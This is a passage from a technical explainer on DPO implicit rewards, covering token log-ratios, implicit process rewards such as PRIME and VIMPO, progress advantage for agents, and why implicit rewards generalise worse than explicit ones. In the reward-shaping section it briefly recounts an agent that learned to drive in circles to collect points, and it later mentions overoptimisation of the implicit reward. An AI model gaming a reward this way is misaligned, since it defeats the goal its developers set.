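| "Guess", wrong | −0.72 | 0 | −1.07 | −1.79 |

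In the first row, "Solution" receives no reward and has a log-ratio of 1.11, while the answer receives the whole reward and has a log-ratio of 0.10. A correct answer was already likely after "Solution", so most of the gain came with that opening word. The word keeps its high log-ratio even when the answer is wrong. Only the totals follow the reward. They are 1.21 for both correct responses and −1.79 for both wrong ones.

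You also can't tell from the log-ratios how a developer divided the reward among the tokens. Suppose the developer adds one point for "Solution" and subtracts it at the last token. A correct response then gets 1, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 0 and 3, and a wrong one gets 1, 0 and −1. The totals don't change, so neither do the optimal policy and its log-ratios.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call such changes reward shaping, and use them to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can add any reward of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each situation, without changing which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the reward. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under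 reward transformations*, describe an agent that learned to drive in circles. An agent can collect points by circling if it gains them for approaching a goal and loses none for moving away. If the added rewards have the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), they sum to zero over a full circle.

The token log-ratio is a shaped reward, with the value V as the potential Φ. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that it leads to the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences as the original token rewards. In text, a prefix has only one possible history, so any two ways of dividing the same total rewards among the tokens differ by this kind of shaping.

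### Errors in a summary

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 dollars to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. Although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries, its log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors and little at the other tokens, even those between them. An advantage should behave this way, because the value falls at the error and later tokens start from the lower level. The evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and the researchers call for larger studies.

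If token log-ratios contain the change in value, searching for the most probable text under the fine-tuned model already takes future reward into account. The researchers also tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which they interpret as overoptimisation of the implicit reward.

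### Step rewards from whole-answer labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Process reward models take a lot of work to train because they normally need a label for every step. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by generating several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, it generates 80 extra solutions.

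Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided this cost by training an implicit reward on whole answers and then reading it off for parts of answers. The score of a prefix is β times the sum of its token log-ratios so far, and the score of a step is the amount it adds. They prove that the prefix score equals

β log (average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's completions)

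where r(y) is the implicit reward of the completed answer. The proof rests on the fact that e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for y. If we average this ratio over the reference model's completions, the part that concerns the completion averages to one, which leaves the ratio for the prefix. For a given implicit reward, the score therefore lies between the average reward of the completions and the highest.

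The identity holds for any two models, so it can't show that a prefix score is accurate. If the implicit reward is inaccurate on typical completions, the prefix score will be inaccurate too.

The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. One copy used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Another used cross-entropy, which treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability that a solution is correct and so doesn't need pairs. To test the copies, they had three other models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and chose the solution whose worst step scored highest. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

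| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO version | 50.4 |
| Cross-entropy version | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8 |
| Best publicly available reward model | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd required 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, counting both data collection and training. Their accuracies were close, so the cross-entropy version's main benefit was saving computation. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the DPO version, but Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that a different training method might make better use of them.

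The last row of the table makes the result less impressive. Picking solutions at random would have given about 39 percent, so the original model's probabilities, with no reward training and no reference model, achieved more than half of the DPO version's gain over random choice. The trained versions also lost little or no accuracy when they scored solutions without the reference model.

Models that had become better at choosing solutions were often worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2 percent of the test problems on its own. After training, the DPO version solved 25.8 percent and the cross-entropy version 28.6 percent. Only one version improved, to 46.6 percent, and it was the worst of the four at choosing solutions.

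Cross-entropy also has a difficulty that comparisons avoid, because the constant β log Z(x) cancels in a comparison, but a label of "correct" applies to the implicit reward itself. The trained model's probabilities must sum to one, which limits how high that reward can be. Suppose β is 0.05, as in these experiments, and the reference model solves a problem half the time. The implicit reward of its correct solutions can then average at most 0.05 × log 2, or 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted 51 percent chance of being correct. Training can raise the average for the recorded solutions above this limit only by favouring them over other correct ones.

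### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these step rewards during reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, trains a policy and an implicit reward model side by side. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), each round has the following steps:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers.
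2. The algorithm keeps problems of medium difficulty.
3. The implicit reward model computes a log-ratio for every token, and a cross-entropy step updates it on the checked answers.
4. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the final results into advantages and updates the policy.

The reward model needs no labels beyond the checks that reinforcement learning already uses, so it can keep learning as the policy changes.

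The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on example solutions and then applied PRIME. The paper reports an average improvement of 15.1 percent over the model trained only on examples. The finished model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the Qwen developers' own fine-tuned version, on seven tests with a tenth of its training data. The model card, Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists 230,000 example solutions and no separate reward data for the PRIME model, compared with 2.5 million example solutions and 618,000 reward data items for the Qwen model.

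These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the token rewards, since reinforcement learning on final answers alone would also have improved the model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, later compared PRIME with GRPO using only checked answers. On five sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy in percent was:

| Starting model | GRPO, final answers only | PRIME |
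|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 9.2 |

PRIME was slightly better with the Qwen models and slightly worse with the Llama models, so any benefit from the token rewards was small here.

### Trained on totals, used on prefixes

In the same paper, published in April 2026, Gao, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation. Training constrains only the total log-ratio of a finished solution, but PRIME and similar methods use the log-ratios of its parts. If a solution is correct, training can fit the label by raising the log-ratio of the decisive step or of a standard phrase that happens to be common in correct solutions.

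This is consistent with the identity that Yuan and colleagues proved. If the totals were right for every possible response, they would determine the term for each token, as they do in the table with "Solution" and "Guess". Real training data contain only a few of the huge number of possible solutions to each problem, so they leave the terms largely undetermined.

The proposed remedy is to train on prefixes directly. For each prefix of a solution, the method computes the average log-ratio per token so far, multiplied by β, and calls this v. The loss for the prefix is

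- −log σ(v − m) if the solution ends correctly
- −log(1 − σ(v + m)) if it ends wrongly

where m is a margin that pushes the two groups apart. A prefix of a failed solution may contain no mistake, but the final result is still a sample of how often solutions succeed from that point. When the reward model learns alongside the policy, the method also adds an offset for each problem, based on how often the policy solves it. This supplies the constant that is missing from the cross-entropy version.

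The researchers tested the method on ProcessBench, where a model must locate the first error in a solution. ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from those used in training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and, for comparison, accuracy in choosing among several finished solutions.

| Model | Locating errors: trained on totals | Locating errors: trained on prefixes | Choosing solutions: trained on totals | Choosing solutions: trained on prefixes |
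|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Training on prefixes helped much more with locating errors than with choosing solutions. The objection predicts this, because choosing a solution depends mostly on totals. The gain was smallest for the largest model, so larger models may learn sensible token terms from totals alone. Weighting early prefixes more helped further with locating errors, and weighting late ones more helped with choosing solutions.

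Unreliable token rewards can also make reinforcement learning worse. With GRPO alone, Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy was 14.5 percent. Adding rewards from the version trained on totals lowered it to 13.3 percent, while adding rewards from the version trained on prefixes raised it to 16.3 percent.

A language model gives probabilities for every token in its vocabulary, so the reward model can also score tokens that the policy considered likely but didn't choose. Also updating the policy on these tokens raised accuracy to 16.7 percent, and from 36.3 to 37.7 percent for Qwen3-8B. The Llama models gained at most half a point.

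### VIMPO

VIMPO, introduced in June 2026, does without a separate reward model. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use the log-ratios of the policy in training and push their total towards the observed reward. For a solution with reward R, the loss is

½ [Σ (β × token log-ratio − β × KL at that token) − (R − R̄)]²

where R̄ is the average reward of several solutions to the same problem. R̄ serves as an estimate of the prompt's value, so the method gets the missing constant by sampling.

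The KL term appears because the paper defines value as expected reward without the penalty. The KL divergence at a token is the average log-ratio over the policy's possible choices there, so subtracting it makes the average advantage zero. For responses longer than one token, the policy that satisfies this condition isn't quite π*, because the value at each token leaves out the penalty on later tokens.

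A second part of the training applies a PPO-style update in which each token's advantage is β times its log-ratio, minus the KL term. The reward doesn't enter this update directly, so the update mainly amplifies changes that the first part has begun. In an ablation, the model still learned without the second part, but more slowly, and it stayed closer to the reference model.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with VIMPO and with GRPO. The average score on four mathematics tests rose from 21.1 percent to 39.5 percent with VIMPO and to 37.4 percent with GRPO. When they flipped a quarter of the correctness labels at random, VIMPO scored 35.9 percent after 200 steps and GRPO scored 32.2 percent. They ran each experiment only once and tuned VIMPO's two extra settings, so the two-point lead is tentative. They did not compare VIMPO with methods that train a separate network to estimate values.

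The log-ratios probably stay far from the values that would minimize the loss. With the paper's β of 0.0005, a correct solution to a problem that the model solves half the time would need a total log-ratio 1,000 above the sum of the KL terms. The loss can still push training in a useful direction, but the resulting log-ratios are probably not accurate estimates of value.

### Agents in an uncertain environment

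An agent is a language model that acts over many turns, for example by searching a website or talking to a customer. After each action, the environment adds text that the agent didn't choose, such as search results or a reply, and the same action can lead to different text. The value of the next prefix is then uncertain when the agent acts, and the equation for a token becomes

β × log-ratio = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

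where E[V(s′)] is the average value over the possible next prefixes.

The values no longer cancel in the sum, because one token's term contains the value expected before the environment responds, and the next token's term subtracts the value of the prefix that actually resulted. Over a whole attempt, β times the log-ratio equals the total reward, minus the value of the prompt, minus the sum of these chance differences, each measured as the actual value minus the expected value.

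Suppose a shopping agent can buy an acceptable item for a reward of 0.8, or try another shop, where it has a half chance of finding the perfect item for a reward of 2 and otherwise earns nothing. The reference model makes each choice half the time, and β is 1. Trying the other shop has an expected reward of 1, so its log-ratio is 0.10, while buying the acceptable item has a log-ratio of −0.10. An agent that tries the other shop and finds nothing therefore gets a higher total log-ratio than one that buys the acceptable item, although it earns less.

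In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the reward can't be recovered here and use the log-ratio to measure how good each action was. They call this measure the progress advantage and prove that, for an optimal policy, it equals the advantage even when the environment is random. Computing it requires no training, only a pair of checkpoints, which for published models are usually the final model and its base model.

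They first used it to choose among eight attempts at each task on four tests of tool-using agents. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Method of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best other scoring method | 33.6 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came mostly from the online shopping and airline customer service tests. On the other two tests, progress advantage did no better than a single attempt in which the model always picked its most probable token. For each task, the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores, which favours their method, although they report that a single fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

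In a second application, they used progress advantage to predict whether an attempt at a customer-service task would succeed. They measured accuracy by how often a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Across four models, it reached 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, did better than progress advantage for three of the four models on the retail tasks but for only one on the airline tasks.

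The theory assumes that the final model maximizes some reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the chosen reference model, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can rarely check this. The log-ratio between a final model and its base also reflects imitation training and any other stage between the two. To measure the effect of using the wrong reference, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games and chose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles.

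In Sokoban, a box-pushing game where every move has a predictable result, choosing attempts by progress advantage with the true reference found a successful one for every puzzle. With the earlier base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Averaging the weights of the base model and the final model to make a substitute reference closed about 60 percent of the gap to the true reference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80 percent of the time, all three references gave similar gains over random choice and remained far from a perfect choice. An attempt in FrozenLake can succeed or fail by luck, and progress advantage measures only the agent's decisions.

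## How well the log-ratio ranks new answers, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, researchers at Apple and two universities found that DPO's implicit reward ranked answers like those in its training data about as well as an explicit reward model did, but usually ranked answers from other sources less well. This gap exists even though DPO minimises the same loss used to train an explicit reward model and, in theory, the two kinds of reward can express the same preferences. Two groups later proposed different explanations. One starts from the idea that judging a good answer is easier than writing one, and the other from the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording.

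### A matched comparison

A fair test starts both rewards from the same language model and trains them on the same comparisons. The only difference is that the explicit reward comes from a linear head and the implicit one from the log-ratio. Researchers then count how often each reward scores the preferred response higher in new pairs. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Neither the missing constant nor β affects which response in a pair scores higher.

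Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this test on three open chat models with 2 or 7 billion weights. They trained each model on one of three sets of comparisons, then tested it on new pairs from the same set and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the accuracies in percent were:

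| Reward | New pairs from the training dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| Implicit | 76.7 | 63.5 |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52 percent of experiments on the training dataset and in more than 90 percent on other datasets. Across all their shifted settings, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at most. Changing the dataset affected accuracy more than the type of reward did, lowering it by about 10 points for the explicit reward and about 13 for the implicit reward.

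One further experiment changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and another changed only the model that wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both.

There were exceptions when the smallest model learned from users' votes on the website Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward scored about a point higher than the explicit reward on two of the other datasets, and 60.1 percent against 56.3 on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs on chat, safety and reasoning. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

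A difference of a few points can matter when the reward is used to label new training data. Lin and colleagues had a DPO-trained model write new responses, ranked them with one of the two rewards and applied DPO again. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

Explicit reward models also scored higher on *RMGAP* (May 2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, although the models it compares weren't matched for training data. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while explicit reward models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged between 61.9 and 70.0.

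### When both routes should give the same model

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks when RLHF and DPO should produce the same model. If explicit reward models and implicit rewards can express exactly the same set of rewards, then the same reward makes the recorded choices most probable in both cases. RLHF finds this reward and then computes its optimal policy, whose implicit reward is that same reward. DPO finds that policy directly.

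The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the best policies, and these assumptions may not hold for real networks. A more general argument supports the same conclusion. An explicit reward model contains only information from the comparisons and the starting model, and DPO has access to both.

To test this in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained one copy with DPO on recorded human comparisons. For another, they trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The two DPO runs differed only in their data. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. The figures come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

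| Training | 1.4 billion weights | 2.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on recorded comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on new summaries ranked by the explicit reward | 56.1 | 60.8 |

A second pass over the recorded comparisons raised the smaller model's win rate from 49.7 to only 52.2 percent. Training the same initial DPO model on newly ranked summaries raised the win rate to 59.3 percent. The explicit reward model had therefore learned something useful from the comparisons that DPO had not.

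The researchers also compared the rewards on unseen human comparisons. For models with 1.4 billion weights, the explicit reward gave the human choice a typical probability of 0.593, and DPO's implicit reward gave it 0.526. A third reward, the log-probability of a policy trained without a reference model, gave it 0.567. These figures partly reflect the scale of the rewards, because a reward that ranked every pair correctly by 0.1 points would score only 0.525. But the three rewards ranked in the same order when the researchers used them to choose the best of 25 summaries, where scale doesn't matter.

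### Is it easier to judge than to write?

Swamy and colleagues argue that the implicit reward ranks less well because it has to represent a whole policy. Recognising a good summary may take a simpler function than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns a simple reward and then needs to consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to learn a good policy directly from the same limited data.

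Some of their results fit this explanation. A reward model with 1.4 billion weights chose among the summaries of a 6.9-billion-weight policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. They also devised two tasks in which writing should be no harder than judging, and reported the results in the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

In one task, the summaries were only two words long. The win rate was 21.9 percent with DPO and 23.2 percent after further training with an explicit reward. In the other, the true reward was the word overlap with a hidden human-written summary. A model could judge this perfectly only if it had the hidden summary, which it could then copy. The overlap score was 0.354 with DPO and 0.352 after further training with the explicit reward. The explicit reward's advantage nearly disappeared in both tasks, as the explanation predicts.

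In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation for the difference in ranking. An implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, so it can rank correct answers above wrong ones even if the model almost never produces them. They prove that it can score every correct answer δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 0.01 and δ = 0.069, this factor is about 1,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could rank all answers perfectly and still find one only once in a million.

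They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method quickly finds a valid one in every large network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs of routes through networks of ten points, with one valid cycle in each pair. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit reward did so 98.0 percent of the time. When asked for a route, the model with the implicit reward did not produce a valid cycle for any of the 1,200 networks.

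The experiment shows that a model's implicit reward can judge answers well even if the model can't write them, at least on a small artificial task. It doesn't rule out that the difference in difficulty between judging and writing affects the quality of the trained policy, which most of Swamy and colleagues' experiments measured. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference may help explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO.

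### What one training step does to other responses

Razin and colleagues derive their own explanation by calculating how a training step on one pair changes the reward of a response outside that pair. To simplify the calculation, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer.

For an explicit reward, a step on a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l changes the reward of another response y by

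η × σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) × ⟨h(y), h(y_w) − h(y_l)⟩

where η is the step size, h is the hidden representation at the end of a response, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point the same way. The reward of y therefore rises if its representation is more like that of y_w than that of y_l. Since these representations capture much of the meaning of a text, a paraphrase of the preferred response should also gain.

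The implicit reward behaves differently because it uses the probabilities of the words themselves. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the possible one-word answers include "yes", "no", "certainly" and "nope". A training step that favours "yes" over "no" raises the score of "yes" by a small amount c and lowers the score of "no" by c. Softmax then rescales all the probabilities.

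| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | +0.7c |
| no | 0.20 | −1.3c |
| certainly | 0.10 | −0.3c |
| nope | 0.05 | −0.3c |

Training lowers the implicit reward of "certainly" and "nope" by the same amount, although "certainly" means the same as the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the implicit reward gives equal scores to any two one-token answers that were absent from the training data, however long training lasts. Its accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50 percent.

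With longer responses, the order can even reverse. The change in implicit reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden representations just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

ρ = m − p − q + s

Here m is 1 if the new token and the training token are the same and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the new token in the training token's position, and q is the probability of the training token in the new token's position. The quantity s is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's probability in one position times its probability in the other. Terms from the preferred response add to the new response's reward, and terms from the rejected response subtract from it.

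The coefficient is positive for matching tokens but often negative for different tokens that could replace each other. If "yes" has probability 0.5 in both positions, "certainly" 0.4 and a third word 0.1, then ρ for "yes" and "certainly" is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Training the model to prefer a response with "yes" can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase with "certainly", because raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of the other.

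### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues checked this prediction with four small models, this time training all the weights. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses agreed, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. The researchers then replaced them with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time.

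An accuracy so far below 50 percent means the implicit reward consistently ranked the wrong paraphrases higher. The choice of phrases may have contributed, because both paraphrases that express agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in training. If so, the implicit reward still depended on particular words, but other paraphrases might have given a less extreme result.

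For a more realistic test, the researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset labelled by GPT-4. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the rewards on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, they trained on 1,000 comparisons of mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

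| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

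The second mathematics dataset provides the strongest evidence for the explanation. The implicit reward's accuracy fell from almost perfect to near chance on a related task, while the explicit reward's did not fall.

The chat results are harder to interpret. Paraphrasing the responses lowered each reward's score by 6 to 7 points, while translating them lowered the explicit reward's score by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. The implicit reward scored lower than the explicit reward on the altered responses mainly because it was already 10.6 points behind on the originals. Razin and colleagues argue that this initial gap has the same cause, since new chat responses often express familiar ideas in different words. Lin and colleagues found almost no such gap, perhaps because they trained on far more comparisons.

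The implicit reward did better than the explicit reward on some new subjects. After training on chat, it ranked 83.0 percent of the code pairs correctly, against 75.4 percent for the explicit reward, and 73.7 percent of the pairs in one of the two mathematics sets, against 51.3 percent. After training on mathematics, it ranked 74.0 percent of the code pairs correctly, against 60.4 percent. Razin and colleagues did not determine why.

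They also tested two other possible causes of the gap, but it remained when they trained the implicit reward without a reference model, and when they applied the explicit reward's linear head to the average representation of all the response's tokens. When they instead asked the language model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward, this reward handled paraphrases about as well as the explicit one. So the problem comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, not from using a language model's probabilities as such.

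Neither explanation accounts for all the results. If the implicit reward ranked answers less well only because writing is harder than judging, it should not have outperformed the explicit reward on code. Dependence on wording does not obviously explain why the explicit reward's advantage nearly vanished with two-word summaries.

### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can make preferred responses less likely along with rejected ones. Razin and other co-authors studied this effect, which they called likelihood displacement, in a separate paper. The effect can make the implicit reward unreliable for responses outside the training data, even when the reward ranks the training pairs correctly.

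Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.30 and a third response 0.40. After training, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The log-ratios are then −1.10, −3.40 and 0.80. The preferred response scores 2.30 higher than the rejected one, as the loss requires, but the third response has the highest implicit reward even though it was never compared with another response. It gained this reward only because the probabilities must sum to one.

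The formula for a single training step shows how this can happen. When the preferred and rejected responses use the same words in similar places, lowering the probability of those words in the rejected response also tends to lower it in the preferred one. Training an explicit reward model can also lower the rewards of both responses, but its rewards have no fixed total, so the rewards of other responses don't automatically rise.

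### The effect of length

A response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so small differences per token add up in long responses. At the exact optimum this causes no length bias, because the total equals the training reward minus a constant, whatever the length. Away from the optimum, a response's length can affect its implicit reward more than its quality does.

The direction of the length bias depends on which model wrote the text, because the log-ratio is positive on average for the fine-tuned model's responses and negative for the reference model's. If text in the fine-tuned model's style averages 0.02 per token, a typical 100-token response scores 2 and a typical 500-token response scores 10, even if the extra text doesn't improve the answer. Extra text in the reference model's style tends to lower the score.

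Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens reduces this effect but changes the reward. The optimal policy for the average log-ratio is generally not the fine-tuned model, so the theoretical justification for using the total does not apply to the average.

Leaving out the reference model can introduce a stronger bias. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes scoring DPO models whose reference model is unavailable by setting π_ref(y|x) to 1 for every response. The reward is then β times the response's log-probability. Because every token has a probability of at most 1, each additional token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Familiar phrases also score well even if fine-tuning did nothing to promote them.

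### Choosing a different pair of models

The log-ratio between a model and its own reference does not always rank answers best. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, computed log-ratios for 221 pairings of existing models, 10 from the Llama-8B family and 11 from the Mistral-7B family. They measured how well each model met human preferences by its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark that tracks people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They also tested how well each log-ratio ranked the pairs of answers in RewardBench.

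The ranking tended to be more accurate when the two models' ArenaHard scores were further apart. When the scores were nearly equal, accuracy was about 50 percent. Many of the models were trained with losses that don't include a reference model, so the log-ratio could be useful even where the theory behind DPO did not apply.

Part of this correlation may be automatic. The number 221 equals 10 × 10 + 11 × 11, which suggests the researchers counted each pair in both orders and also paired each model with itself. Swapping the two models changes the sign of the gap and reverses every ranking, so a pair that ranks answers correctly 70 percent of the time in one order does so 30 percent of the time in the other.

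For models trained with three rounds of DPO, each using the previous round's model as its reference, the log-ratio against the original base model usually ranked answers better than the log-ratio against the actual reference. One possible reason is that the log-ratio against the base model adds up the changes from every round, which strengthens the preferences common to all of them. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which links a single round's log-ratio to that round's training reward, not to the human choices in RewardBench.

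Xu and colleagues call their rule the strong-over-weak hypothesis. *Dr. SoW* (2024), another version of the study, recommends dividing by a weak model from the same family that was not trained on human preferences. One exception to the rule is Meta's own Llama chat model, which scored well on ArenaHard but gave poor log-ratios. The researchers attribute the poor log-ratios to more intensive imitation training. The choice between two weak models can also matter, as it did for the three pairings of Mistral models whose RewardBench scores are in the table.

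| Log-ratio | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO model over imitation-trained model | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| DPO model over base model | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| Imitation-trained model over base model | 52.8 | 67.0 |

The base model was a worse choice here than the stronger, imitation-trained model, mainly because of safety. The last row shows that a log-ratio can rank answers better than chance even when neither model has learned from preferences.

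Xu and colleagues then added subject-specific instructions and examples to the prompt for both models. This raised the first pair's overall score from 77.2 to 82.6. The best trained reward model built on the same Mistral model scored 80.4, and a stronger reward model based on Llama-3 scored 90.4. The DPO model did no better than chance when asked directly which answer was better.

The researchers also used the log-ratios to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the first pair and no added instructions, the model's ArenaHard score rose from 22.3 to 34.6 percent, compared with 30.6 percent when the stronger reward model supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, the stronger reward model's labels led to a higher score, 55.2 percent compared with 39.9 percent. Using the safety instructions for every prompt made the trained model's answers about 50 percent longer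 than before training, even though the researchers had limited the differences in length between preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Adjusting for length lowered this model's win rate from 44.7 to 30.0 percent.

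## What a limited set of weights can express, 2025 to 2026

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately. A real network can't do this, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. Changing any one weight changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

In 2025, two groups examined how a limited set of weights affects the link between rewards and models. One derived a version of the conversion that applies to weights when β is large. It shows that a fine-tuned network can lose much of the reward used to train it, and that DPO can then do worse than no training.

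### A formula for the weights

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, assume that β is large enough to keep the fine-tuned model very close to the reference model. Their derivation uses the gradient ∇log π(y|x), a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the log-probability of response y rises as that weight increases, starting from the reference model. For a small parameter update u = θ − θ_0, multiplying each number by the change in its weight and adding up the results gives the approximate log-ratio:

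log-ratio of y ≈ ∇log π(y|x) · u

Both parts of the training objective then become simple functions of u. Let E stand for the average over prompts and over the reference model's responses. The expected reward changes by about u · E[r ∇log π], because a small rise in a response's log-probability increases its probability in the same proportion. The KL divergence is about half the average squared log-ratio, or ½ u · F u. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, E[∇log π ∇log πᵀ]. It has a row and a column for every weight, and each entry is the average product of two of the gradient's numbers. The score to maximise is

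J(u) ≈ E[r] + u · E[r ∇log π] − (β/2) u · F u

At the maximum the slope is zero, so β F u = E[r ∇log π]. Solving for the weights gives

θ* = θ_0 + (1/β) F⁺ E[r ∇log π]

F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F. F may not have an ordinary inverse, because moving the weights in some directions leaves every probability the same. The pseudo-inverse reverses the effect of F where possible and makes no change in those directions.

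The vector E[r ∇log π] is the ordinary policy gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest for a given distance moved by the weights. Multiplying it by F⁺ gives the direction in which expected reward rises fastest for a given KL divergence. Kakade introduced this direction in 2001 as the natural policy gradient. So for large β, the best fine-tuned model is one natural-gradient step of size 1/β from the reference model. If two weights have the same policy gradient and uncorrelated effects on log-probabilities, but one has twice as strong an effect, that weight moves a quarter as far as the other.

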